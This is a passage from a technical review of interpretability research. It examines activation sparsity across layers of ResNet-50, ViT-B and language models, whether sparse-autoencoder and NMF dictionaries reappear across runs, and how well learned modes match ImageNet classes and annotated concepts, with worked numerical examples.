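Width is not a problem in ViT-B, the vision transformer that Melander and colleagues analysed, because each type of layer is equally wide in all 12 blocks. They measured three types: the token features that leave each block (768 dimensions), the hidden layer of the MLP (3,072) and the output of the attention heads before the network mixes them (768). In the sums, they used tokens, which correspond to image patches, in place of positions.

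As in ResNet-50, contributions were generally sparser than activations. In all three types of layer, the index fell over the early blocks and rose towards the end. (The supplement calls this an "inverted U", but the U is upright.) The MLP's index came close to the maximum near the end and then dropped in the final block. Width can't explain any of these changes, so the late rise is somewhat better evidence than the rise in ResNet-50.

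The architecture might still explain part of it. The standard ViT-B computes its prediction from a single token. In the last block, the other tokens no longer affect the output, so their contributions are zero. Summing over tokens then no longer averages anything out, and the chance level rises towards the values for a single position.

In the attention layers, the index was about 0.1 to 0.2 higher for contributions than for activations. Random gradients could produce a gap of this size. Attention outputs can be negative, so the natural reference is a Gaussian without a ReLU, which has an index of 0.20. Multiplying it by an independent Gaussian gradient that is the same for every token raises the index to 0.36, a gap of 0.16. However, the index for contributions sometimes exceeded 0.5, which this calculation does not explain.

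Melander and colleagues used a random baseline to study whether whole attention heads specialise. Each attention layer in ViT-B has 12 heads. Contributions could be sparse because most come from a few heads, or because the important dimensions are few but scattered over all the heads. To distinguish these cases, they added up the values within each head and computed the index of the 12 sums. They then did the same for 12 random groups of dimensions.

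The real heads scored only slightly higher than the random groups, for both contributions and activations, and the difference was well within the variation between images. The important dimensions therefore seem to be spread across heads. The random baseline is needed because 12 random sums don't score 0. For Gaussian values, the index averages about 0.26, which could be mistaken for a sign of specialised heads.

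### Early results from language models

Two studies from the early 2020s reached opposite conclusions about which transformer layers are sparsest, because they measured different things. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) fitted sparse modes to the activations of four small BERT models and estimated how many modes were active at once. Their measure divides the sum of the loadings by the largest loading and adds a penalty for reconstruction error. With a perfect reconstruction, loadings of (3, 1, 0, 0) would count as 1.33 active modes.

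On artificial data, this estimate was close to the true number for values below 20 and levelled off beyond that. In BERT, the embedding layer, which comes before any processing, was generally the sparsest. The number of active modes then grew with depth and shrank again in the last layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the network first detects more and more features and later keeps only those needed for its prediction. They also found that token embeddings were much sparser than Gaussian noise. Their result concerns the loadings, so every channel could still be active.

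Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, instead counted the active neurons in the hidden layers of MLPs with ReLU. In T5-Base, a language model with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, about half of the neurons were active at the start of training, as expected from random weights. By the end of training, an average of 2.7% were active, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%. The first and last few layers tended to be denser than the middle ones, the reverse of the pattern in BERT.

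The trained network is sparser than chance. A layer in T5-Base has 3,072 hidden neurons, so 2.7% is about 83. If all 83 were equally active, the Hoyer index would be 0.85, and it would be higher if they weren't, compared with about 0.44 for a rectified Gaussian. Dead neurons don't explain the difference. In the first encoder layer, every neuron was active at least occasionally, though about 93.5% were active on fewer than a tenth of the tokens.

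When Li and colleagues widened the MLPs, the share of active neurons fell but the number of active neurons rose. The ResNet-50 result is ambiguous in the same way, because a wider layer can look sparser even when more of its neurons are active.

They also tested whether this sparsity depends on meaningful data by training vision transformers on images with random labels, and on random pixels instead of photographs. In both cases, every layer had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. With an endless supply of random images and labels, which the network could not memorise, some middle layers reached about 10% to 20%, still far below the 50% before training. They suspect that training itself causes much of the sparsity, and they prove for a simplified case that the first gradient steps tend to reduce positive activations. Since sparse activity can develop without any meaningful features to detect,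 a high index is weaker evidence that channels are selective.

### Layer by layer in recent language models

More recent measurements do not show sparsity rising consistently with depth either. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU and an L1 penalty on its MLP activations. On average, fewer than 30 of the 5,632 hidden neurons in a layer were active. The first two layers were the least active, and the number of active neurons then rose to a hump in the first half of the network. The penalty pushed all layers towards sparsity, so a model trained without it might distribute its activity differently.

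Activity also varies widely between tokens within a layer, where the most active token often activated more than ten times as many neurons as the average one. Cetin and colleagues found the least activity on predictable fragments, such as parts of web addresses, and the most on informative words such as "formaldehyde". The first tokens of a passage also activated far more neurons than later ones. A layer's average sparsity therefore depends on the text used to measure it.

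The activations of most current language models contain no exact zeros, so Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) create them in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. They keep the largest activations that together make up a chosen share of the L1 norm and set the rest to zero. They define critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which the model retains at least 99% of its original performance. Unlike the Hoyer index, this measure involves changing the network and checking its output.

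In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by gradually filling in a masked sequence, the earliest and latest layers were the sparsest and the middle ones slightly denser. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose layers are divided into 128 smaller networks called experts, the average sparsity across experts was fairly stable with depth. Szatkowski and colleagues applied the same share of the L1 norm to all layers, so the differences between layers reflect how concentrated their activations are, but don't show how much sparsity each layer could tolerate on its own.

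In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured the sparsity of the hidden state passed from one layer to the next, using the Hoyer index among other measures. This state has the same width at every layer, so their comparison between layers avoids the problem in ResNet-50. As they lengthened the context from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the state became sparser in the final layers, but its sparsity barely changed in the middle layers. The way sparsity varies with depth in a single network can therefore change with the input.

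Jin and colleagues' other experiments focused on the last layer. Its state became sparser when they added wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, chose harder mathematics problems, or supplied a context that contradicted what the model had learned. The contradictory context raised the Hoyer index of Qwen2.5-3B by about 0.04. The effect was noisy for single examples but consistent in the averages. They interpret dense activity as a sign of familiarity and sparse activity as a sign that the model has not fully learned to handle an input. Melander and colleagues, by contrast, associate sparsity with well-developed selectivity. The two views concern different networks and quantities, but they show that the index has no fixed interpretation.

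### Which controls are missing?

Melander and colleagues report none of the controls that would separate learned sparsity from chance, architecture and width in ResNet-50. The most direct control would shuffle the gradients between channels on each image and recompute the index. Suppose two channels have activations of 2 and 1 and gradients of 2 and 1. Their contributions are 4 and 1, with a Hoyer index of 0.49. If we swap the gradients, both contributions are 2 and the index is 0. If the index were consistently higher before shuffling than after it across many images, that would show that large gradients tend to coincide with large activations. If shuffling changed nothing, the gap between contributions and activations could come entirely from the spread of the gradients. This test would take little compute with activation times gradient, which needs only one gradient per unit.

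Comparing all three trends (the index, the signs and the number of components) with those in an untrained ResNet-50 would control for the architecture, including the shrinking maps, the final averaging step and the growing width. Li and colleagues could make this comparison for their ReLU transformers because they measured activity from the start of training. *BitSparse* (2026) tracks a small language model with a squared ReLU in the same way, and the share of zeros rises from about 50% to 82%. It also reports an average of 92.7% for the larger Nemotron-H-8B after training. Training therefore probably increases sparsity in ResNet-50 too, but these results concern activations, so they don't show how much of the increase in contributions is due to learning.

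Comparing blocks of equal width, or reporting the effective number of active channels next to the index, would control for width better than drawing 256 channels at random from every block. If 20 of 2,048 channels are active, a random sample of 256 contains only two or three of them on average, so the layer would still look sparser than one with 20 active channels out of 256. ViT-B comes closest to a comparison at matched width, and its index falls before it rises.

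Computing the Gini index as well would show whether the trend depends on how the measure treats weak activity, since the Hoyer and Gini indices can rank the same pair of layers differently. We would still need the shuffled gradients, because multiplying a rectified Gaussian by an independent Gaussian gradient also raises its Gini index.

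## Does a second run find the same modes?

Most methods for finding modes start from random numbers, so a second run with a different seed can return a different dictionary. This can happen because several dictionaries fit the data equally well, or because one fits best but training doesn't always find it.

### Many dictionaries can fit the same data

Suppose the dog mode is still (2, 1, 0, 0) and the car mode (0, 0, 1, 3), but every photograph contains both a dog and a car. Three photographs have loadings of (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), so their activity is (2, 1, 1, 3), (4, 2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 2, 6).

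We can replace the dog mode with (2, 1, 0.5, 1.5), which is the old mode plus half of the car mode. To compensate, we lower each car loading by half the dog loading, which gives loadings of (1, 0.5), (2, 0) and (1, 1.5). The reconstruction is still exact and nothing is negative, but the "dog" mode now involves all four channels and its Hoyer index has dropped from 0.66 to 0.17.

Adding any smaller share of the car mode also works, as does adding up to half of the dog mode to the car mode, so there are infinitely many exact dictionaries. Adding more than half would require a negative loading on one of the images.

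A photograph of a dog alone would determine the dog mode, because the altered dog mode includes half a car, which only a car loading of −0.5 could cancel. The car mode would stay ambiguous until we also had a photograph of a car alone. Gillis and Rajkó (2022) show in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that a factorisation with two modes is unique, up to the order and scale of the modes, if and only if each mode has a channel that the other lacks and appears on some input without the other. The original four images meet this condition. Researchers who identify materials in hyperspectral images call the requirement for unmixed inputs the pure-pixel assumption, according to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025).

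A preference for sparsity can also single out one dictionary, but which one depends on what we make sparse:

| Modes | Average Hoyer index of the modes | Non-zero loadings (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3) | 0.70 | 6 |
| (2, 1, 0.5, 1.5) and (0, 0, 1, 3) | 0.45 | 5 |
| (2, 1, 0.5, 1.5) and (1, 0.5, 1, 3) | 0.27 | 4 |

If we prefer sparse modes, we recover the dog and the car, but if we prefer sparse loadings, we get the last row, whose modes are just the second and third images at half strength. Either preference makes the answer unique, so finding the same modes again doesn't mean the answer is right.

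### When is the answer unique?

Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, treat each input as a point in space. The non-negative combinations of the modes form a cone, and NMF has to find a cone that contains all the data and stays within the region where every value is non-negative. If every entry of the data matrix is positive, the data doesn't touch the edge of that region and many cones fit between the two, so the factorization can be unique only if the data contains zeros.

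They prove that NMF recovers the true modes if three conditions hold:

1. Each image is a non-negative sum of parts, and each part can take several positions.
2. Every part in every position has a pixel that is active for it and for nothing else.
3. The data include every combination of positions.

They tested this on 256 drawings of a swimmer with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF found all 16 combinations of limb and position, but traces of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso breaks the conditions because it is in every drawing. Each limb is in exactly one position per drawing, so NMF can attach the torso to all four positions of one limb, and the torso will still appear once in each reconstructed image.

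Hidden layers may have the same problem. In CODEC, a channel's summed activation is zero only if the channel is inactive at every position in the image. Many summed activations are therefore probably positive on nearly all images, and in that case non-negativity alone leaves the modes ambiguous. But CODEC's loadings are also almost binary, which further restricts the possible modes, so we can't tell from the theorem whether they are unique.

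Related concepts can also prevent an NMF from being unique. Gillis and Rajkó show that uniqueness fails if one mode uses every channel of another. Suppose a "husky" mode uses all the channels of a "dog" mode and a few more. We can subtract a little of the dog mode from the husky mode and raise the dog loading on photographs of huskies to compensate. Some sufficient conditions for uniqueness are weaker than Donoho and Stodden's, but the best-known one is computationally hard to check. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that loadings are often sparse enough to satisfy it but modes often aren't, which is one reason to add sparsity constraints to NMF.

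Semi-NMF needs such a constraint even more. Its modes can have negative entries, so the cone can always widen. For example, the modes (2, 1, −1, −3) and (0, 0, 1, 3) reproduce every image in this section, including a dog alone, with non-negative loadings. So in the method of Shafran and colleagues, only the step that keeps the largest entries of each mode can make the modes unique.

Sparse-coding theory relies on sparse loadings instead. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume that at most k of m modes are active on each input, and that no two different sets of loadings with at most k non-zero entries produce the same activity. Given enough varied inputs, any other dictionary that rebuilds the data exactly with k modes per input has the same modes, apart from order and scale. This holds even if there are more modes than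 channels. However, the limit has to exclude some loadings, and a limit of two modes per image excludes none in the dog and car example.

One of the guarantees requires k + 1 random inputs for every possible combination of k modes. With 100 modes and two active at a time, that is 14,850 inputs. With 16,384 modes and 64 active, it is more than 10¹⁸⁰. Fewer inputs may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that for an autoencoder of that size. It also assumes perfect reconstruction, which real autoencoders don't achieve.

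Klindt and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that a network trained to classify learns the hidden variables behind its data up to a linear transformation, and that sparse coding can then recover those variables. Their argument assumes that such variables exist, that the variables are sparse, and that training reached the best possible solution. They acknowledge that the first assumption is somewhat controversial.

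### How stable are CODEC's modes?

Melander and colleagues refitted CODEC on four layers of ResNet-50 (3, 7, 13 and 15), changing one setting at a time and comparing the results with their standard version:

| Setting | Values | Agreement with the standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | three seeds | nearly identical in all four layers |
| L1 penalty | 0, 0.0001, 0.01 | hardly affected |
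| Loading threshold | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | moderate variation, mostly in the middle layers at low thresholds |
| Modes per channel | 1, 3, 5 | lower in later layers with one mode per channel |
| Hidden units in the encoder | 128 to 4,096 | lower if the encoder is too small |
| Non-negative modes | on, off | moderate effect |

They describe the smallest dictionary as less stable, but the comparison shows only that it differs from the standard version. Repeated runs of the small dictionary might still agree with one another.

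The result for seeds is also weaker than it sounds, because Melander and colleagues don't compare individual modes. For each ImageNet class, they add up all the modes whose loadings have a correlation above 0.2 with that class, and compare the sums. (If no mode reaches 0.2, they use the one with the highest correlation.) Suppose the "panda" modes are (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) in one run, and (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1) in another. Both pairs add up to (2, 2, 1, 1), so the sums have a correlation of 1. But no mode in the first run has a cosine similarity above 0.63 with any mode in the second. (Cosine similarity is 1 for modes that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

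The sums may agree because both runs fit the same data. Any accurate dictionary has to reproduce the typical contributions for pandas, however it divides them into modes. Melander and colleagues report that different settings produced different numbers of modes for the "black widow" class, while the sums stayed strikingly similar. This is good evidence that CODEC's class patterns are repeatable, but it doesn't show whether a particular mode would reappear.

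Matching the modes one by one would take little extra work, because CODEC is quick to refit. The comparison would need a chance baseline, since non-negative modes overlap even if they are unrelated. In a wide layer with independent weights, two modes that each have a Hoyer index of H have an expected cosine similarity of about (1 − H)². This expected similarity is 0.25 for an index of 0.5 and 0.01 for an index of 0.9, so a high similarity between very sparse modes would be hard to explain by chance.

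### Matching modes one to one

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this kind of test on language models. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 modes, on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order for both and varied only the starting weights.

The order of modes in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs modes one-to-one across the two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder weights, which are the modes, and once on the encoder weights, which detect them. They counted a mode as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

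Only 42% of the modes were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 modes, 30% were shared. The similarities fell into two groups, close matches and poor ones, so these percentages don't depend much on the exact threshold for a match. Most of the unmatched modes still had no match after more runs with different seeds. Among nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the modes in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

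When Paulo and Belrose kept the other settings fixed, larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs, and so did dictionaries with more active modes per input. Longer training increased the overlap. They conclude that sparse autoencoders provide useful ways to divide up a layer's activity, but not a universal list of the features a model uses.

Stability scores from different papers aren't always comparable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three: the average similarity of each mode to its nearest counterpart, the share of modes whose nearest counterpart exceeds 0.7, and the stricter share that Paulo and Belrose use. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) want researchers to routinely report consistency between runs, and propose a score that averages the similarity of matched modes over pairs of runs. They obtained 0.80 for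 TopK autoencoders on a language model. That average can't be compared directly with a share of matching modes such as 42%. An average of 0.80 could come from 60% of the modes having a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.575, in which case only 60% would match at a threshold of 0.7.

### Which modes come back?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 modes. For each mode, they measured the share of the other 95 runs that contained a mode with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average share was about 75%. They call a mode stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. By this definition, 52% of the modes were stable and 10% were unstable.

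The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

| Autoencoder | Active modes per token | Stable modes | Unstable modes | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 76% | 0.6% | 86% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3.4% | 88% |
| TopK | 32 | 62% | 5.3% | 86% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 9.8% | 89% |

Among the TopK autoencoders, allowing more active modes improved the fit but made the modes less stable, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose's results. The L1 autoencoders were the most stable. The L1 autoencoder with 91 active modes explained about as much variance as the TopK autoencoder with 32, so its main disadvantage was that it was less sparse.

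Training on more text reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds an even stronger effect of K. After a billion tokens, about 64% of modes were stable with K = 64 and 56% with K = 128, but almost none were with K = 256.

The unstable modes in GPT-2 were active less often than the stable ones, and removing four times as many unstable modes as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable modes also occupied fewer dimensions, and their main directions in one run accounted for most of the unstable modes in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often find the same subspace but with different axes.

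Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 100 known modes. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while modes for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two different directions in a plane can describe every point in it, so the data do little to determine which directions an autoencoder uses. This shows that crowding can cause instability, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't prove that all unstable modes in real networks arise this way.

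Crowding also seems to matter in real dictionaries. *Neighbor Crowding* uses six statistics from a single run to predict which modes will be stable. Given one stable and one unstable mode, the prediction ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time. Crowding alone achieves 81% or 86%, depending on how many seeds define stability. If this holds for other models, we could flag modes that are likely to be unstable without training a second autoencoder.

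### Making the modes more stable

One remedy is to anchor each mode to archetypes derived from the activations, as Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) do for large vision models in *Archetypal SAE*. In one example, their version of a TopK autoencoder found separate modes for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws, and these modes had more structure than those from the unconstrained version.

Anchoring gives different runs a common reference, but it doesn't guarantee that the modes are the true components. For the three images that each contain a dog and a car, modes close to actual inputs would also mix dog and car, and every run could return the same mixtures.

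Gerasimov and colleagues instead combined the dictionaries from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the modes that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. This method avoids the loss of accuracy seen with the L1 penalty, but it requires training several autoencoders first.

Stability is still a useful check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable modes fell sharply. Reappearing modes therefore depend on something the network has learned, not just on the autoencoder's design.

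### Feature splitting

A mode can also split into several when the dictionary is larger, which is called feature splitting. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues found a mode for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, that mode split into three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that some modes in larger dictionaries combined several modes from smaller ones. A small dictionary is therefore not just a coarse version of a large one, as it would be if modes only split. They also trained a second autoencoder on the modes of the first, which broke many of them down into sparse combinations of simpler parts. A larger dictionary can contain more complex modes as well as more specific ones, so no size stands out as the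 correct one.

One-to-one matching can't measure this kind of change properly. For the last block of ResNet-50, CODEC has 6,144 modes at its standard size and 10,240 at the largest size tested, so at least 4,096 modes in the larger dictionary would be unmatched, even if each were a finer version of a mode in the smaller one. Melander and colleagues consider the extra modes redundant because more of them were related to classes, but their sums were no more closely related to the classes. Copies of the same pattern would be less of a concern than new combinations, but summing the modes doesn't distinguish between the two.

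### Is a stable subspace enough?

How much a difference between runs matters depends on whether we need the individual modes or only the subspace they span. All the alternative dictionaries for the three images span the same plane, so projecting the activity onto that plane or removing that plane from the layer gives the same result with any of them. The number of dimensions the activity occupies is also the same.

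Comparing the subspaces from two runs is informative only if they are smaller than the whole layer. A dictionary with three times as many modes as channels usually spans every dimension, so two runs would match whichever modes they found. Even the unstable modes in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 60% of the total, and a random subspace that large would capture about 60% of a typical direction. Gerasimov and colleagues provide stronger evidence by showing that the match between runs also holds for smaller sets of leading directions.

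CODEC's summed class patterns agree between seeds, but this doesn't show that the modes span the same subspace. The two pairs of "panda" modes above, for example, have the same sum but span different planes. The agreement therefore supports using the sum for a class, but not other combinations of its modes.

To name, count or score single modes, we also need the axes to be stable. A mode's Hoyer index depends on its axis, and in the example it fell from 0.66 to 0.17 while the plane stayed the same. Unstable axes also make it risky to choose which channels to remove. The two strongest channels of (2, 1, 0, 0) are both dog channels, but the two strongest channels of (2, 1, 0.5, 1.5) are 1 and 4. Channel 4 is a car channel, so we would remove it while trying to remove the dog.

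A mode that only one run finds can still be useful. If it reliably detects legal citations, for example, we can use it as a detector as long as we keep that run's dictionary. But a single run misses many modes that other runs find, so the absence of a mode for some concept is poor evidence that the network doesn't represent that concept.

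## Do the modes match anything a person can recognise?

A mode that appears in every run may still not match anything a person can recognise. One way to check is to compare its loadings with labels people have already given the inputs, such as "violin" for a photograph of a violin. Another is to look at the inputs on which the mode is most active, describe what they have in common, and test that description on new inputs.

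### Correlation with ImageNet classes

Melander and colleagues compared the modes with ImageNet's existing labels for 1,000 classes. For every mode and class, they calculated the correlation between the mode's loadings on the 50,000 validation images and a variable that is 1 for images of the class and 0 for all others. In ResNet-50, contribution modes correlated more strongly with classes than activation modes did, especially in the middle layers, where the average class also had more contribution modes related to it. The mode that best matched "panda" had channel weights similar to the average contributions on panda photographs (r = 0.6), but it captured only part of the class's pattern.

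Contribution modes also matched classes better than single channels did. Melander and colleagues take this as a sign that CODEC finds meaningful combinations of channels, but some of the advantage may come from the threshold on the loadings. Suppose a channel's values follow a bell curve and are four standard deviations higher on the 50 images of one class. The channel's correlation with that class is only 0.13 because the class is rare. If we replace values more than three standard deviations above the usual mean with 1 and all others with 0, the correlation rises to 0.57, even though we haven't combined any channels. Applying a threshold to the single channels would make the comparison fairer. The comparison between contribution modes and activation modes doesn't have this problem, because both come from the same kind of autoencoder.

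In the token features and attention layers of the vision transformer ViT-B, modes again matched classes better than single dimensions did, but here activation modes matched them better than contribution modes did. So contributions don't always produce modes that match classes better, even though they worked better for choosing which dimensions to remove.

### What does a correlation of 0.2 mean?

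Melander and colleagues count a mode as related to a class if their correlation is above 0.2. CODEC's loadings appear to be nearly binary, so we can treat each mode as either on or off. For a rare class, the correlation is then roughly the square root of the product of two shares: the share of the class's images on which the mode is active, and the share of the mode's active images that belong to the class. With 50 images per class, this gives:

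| Images on which the mode is active | Correlation with the class |
|---|---|
| All 50 of the class and no others | 1.00 |
| All 50 of the class and 50 others | 0.71 |
| 25 of the class and 25 others | 0.50 |
| 3 of the class and no others | 0.24 |
| All 50 of the class and 1,170 others | 0.20 |
| All images of 100 classes, including this one | 0.09 |

A mode can therefore reach a correlation of 0.2 with a class even if only 4% of the images that activate it belong to that class. Someone who looked through those images would be unlikely to name the mode after the class. A correlation of 0.2 is still far above chance, since unrelated loadings would typically have correlations within about 0.01 of zero. It shows that the mode and the class are related, but not that the mode detects the class.

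The threshold also excludes some modes that would be easy to name. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, so a perfect dog detector would have a correlation below 0.1 with each breed. Melander and colleagues avoided this by treating all the breeds as one class. Identifying a perfect detector of fur or wheels in the same way would require labels for those features, which ImageNet doesn't provide.

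### Does the target give the answer away?

The autoencoder never receives the class labels, but the contributions already depend on the network's prediction, because each image's contributions are to the logit of its predicted class. In the last block of ResNet-50, a channel's contribution is its activation relative to the baseline, multiplied by the weight connecting it to that class.

Suppose the "dog" logit is twice the activation of channel 1 and the "wolf" logit is twice the activation of channel 2. One image has activations of (5.1, 5) and another has (5, 5.1). These are almost identical, but the network classifies the first image as a dog and the second as a wolf. With a baseline of zero, the channels' contributions to the predicted class's logit are (10.2, 0) for the first image and (0, 10.2) for the second. Modes fitted to these contributions would separate the two classes easily,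 but modes fitted to the activations might not.

A mode that only reflected the network's prediction would still correlate strongly with the true class. If the network recognises 40 of the 50 violins and mistakes 10 other objects for violins, a mode that is active whenever the network predicts "violin" has a correlation of 0.80 with the true class. That correlation wouldn't tell us whether the hidden layer distinguishes violins from other objects.

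Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, studied a similar problem with attributions to input features. If we compute attributions for the true label and keep only the highest-scoring features, we may discard the evidence against that label. In their example, a hospital note reads "denies chest pain", and dropping "denies" could make readmission look 80% likely when it is 55% likely given the full note.

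They prove that attributions for the predicted label can't leak the true label on average in this way, because the prediction is computed from the input. But such attributions can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is. CODEC's modes aren't subsets of input features, so the proofs don't apply to them directly, but the same distinction is useful. The contributions contain no outside information about the true class, but they emphasise the evidence for the network's answer, particularly since CODEC discards negative contributions.

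This could also explain why contributions have the largest advantage in the middle layers. In early layers, the gradient for a class probably varies a lot from image to image, so it adds little consistent information about the class. In the last block, the gradient is the same for every image with the same prediction, but the activations also separate the classes well by then. In the middle layers, the gradients may already be fairly consistent within a class while the activations still overlap. The ViT-B result is evidence that circularity isn't the whole explanation, because ViT-B's contributions also refer to the predicted class, yet its activation modes had higher correlations than its contribution modes.

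Another target could help settle the question, but Melander and colleagues report class correlations only for targets based on the predicted class, not for the entropy or the difference between the top two logits. Entropy wouldn't be a clean test anyway, because contributions to it would still depend heavily on which class is ahead. For example, if three classes have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is twice as sensitive to the leading logit as to either of the others.

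The sum of all 1,000 logits would be a better choice, because its gradient in the last block is the same for every image. Melander and colleagues have computed contributions to this sum for an example channel. We could also assign each image a random class and compute contributions to that class's logit. The assigned class would be unrelated to the image's content, so any match between the modes and the assigned classes could only come from the gradients.

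### Tracing a mode back to pixels

To see what a mode responds to, Melander and colleagues draw a contribution map, which shows the pixels that affect the output through the mode's strongest channels. For pixel i, the value of the map is

xᵢ × Σ (∂y/∂h)(∂h/∂xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the pixel's value, y is the output, and the sum runs over all positions h in the selected channels. Suppose y = 3h₁ + h₂, with h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 5x₂, and the two pixels have values of 1 and 2. For the whole network, the map is (6, 16), so the second pixel looks more important. For a mode that contains only channel 1, the map is (6, 6), because most of the second pixel's effect passes through channel 2.

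The main example uses two modes from block 7 of ResNet-50 that correlate strongly with "violin". On four images from different classes, the maps highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, which often appear in photographs of violins. These features describe the modes better than the class label does, and they suggest why a mode in a middle layer can correlate with a class while being active on many other images.

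The example is easy to recognise, but it shows only two modes, and Melander and colleagues don't report testing whether people who don't know the modes' classes can identify the features. The processing also makes the maps look cleaner than the underlying values. Melander and colleagues keep only positive contributions, smooth the map, scale it to between 0 and 1, multiply it by seven and cap it at 1, so every pixel above a seventh of the maximum appears at full strength.

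Melander and colleagues draw the maps by multiplying the input by the gradient, so the pixels in a map may not add up to the contribution that CODEC used to find the mode. Integrated gradients can break that contribution down exactly by pixel, but they take more computation.

### Modes and annotated attributes

Class labels are too coarse to identify a mode for shiny wood, but some datasets have more detailed labels. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs labelled with attributes such as the colour and pattern of each body part, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and looked for the modes that best matched each attribute or object.

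A concept may be split across several modes, so they also compared each concept with groups of up to three modes, counting a group as active if any of its modes was active. This works when each mode covers one variety of the concept, such as striped bellies in one species. It wouldn't work for their own example, in which one mode responds to stripes and another to bellies, because the group would also be active for a bird with a plain belly. Groups still matched the annotations consistently better than single modes did.

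Klotz and colleagues then tested whether the matched modes respond to the concept itself, because a mode that matches "umbrella" might instead respond to rain or crowds. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, for example by changing a bird's breast from solid to spotted or removing an umbrella from a street. A mode that represents the feature should switch on when the feature appears and off when it disappears.

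Modes that matched the annotations well didn't always pass this test. On the bird photographs, TopK autoencoders matched the annotations better as they grew, up to 2,048 modes, but their response to the edited pictures peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Across all the autoencoders trained on everyday scenes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated for groups of modes and negatively correlated for single modes. A larger autoencoder has more modes, so it is more likely to have one that matches an attribute for the wrong reason.

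CODEC's class correlations are matching scores of this kind, but there is no corresponding test on edited images. Removing the violin from a photograph while leaving the player's hands in place would show whether a "violin" mode depends on the violin or the hands. Keeping the contribution target fixed at "violin" for both pictures would also help with the circularity problem, because a change in the loading could not simply come from a change of target.

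### Descriptions in words

Modes in language models rarely have ready-made labels, so researchers write descriptions and then test them. Because there can be thousands or millions of modes, they usually use another language model for both steps. EleutherAI, a research organisation, estimates that describing 1.5 million modes of GPT-2 with Llama 3.1 would cost about $1,300. It reports that the descriptions are similar to those written by people.

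Shafran and colleagues used this approach to evaluate semi-NMF on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o-mini read the contexts in which each mode was most active and described what they had in common. For each description, the researchers generated five sentences that expressed the concept and five neutral ones. They then measured the cosine similarity between the mode and the activations at each token, took the highest value in each sentence, and averaged these values within each set. The concept-detection score is the logarithm of the first set's average divided by the second's. Averages of 0.4 and 0.2 give a score of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and equal averages give 0.

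More than 75% of the modes had positive scores, whereas we would expect about half to if the descriptions were irrelevant to their modes. A share of 75% could mean that half of the modes matched their descriptions and the other half scored above or below zero at random. A positive score is also easy to get, since averages of 0.21 and 0.20 are enough, so the size of the scores is more informative than their sign. The choice of text may have helped too, because the sentences used to fit the modes were written around 20 chosen concepts.

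Semi-NMF's scores were similar to or higher than those of publicly available sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's output. They were also higher than those of small autoencoders with the same number of modes trained on the same sentences, but these were difficult to train. The descriptions for the public autoencoders came from Neuronpedia, an online collection, so differences in description quality may have affected that comparison. Shafran and colleagues suggest that semi-NMF's direct link between modes and contexts may also have raised its scores.

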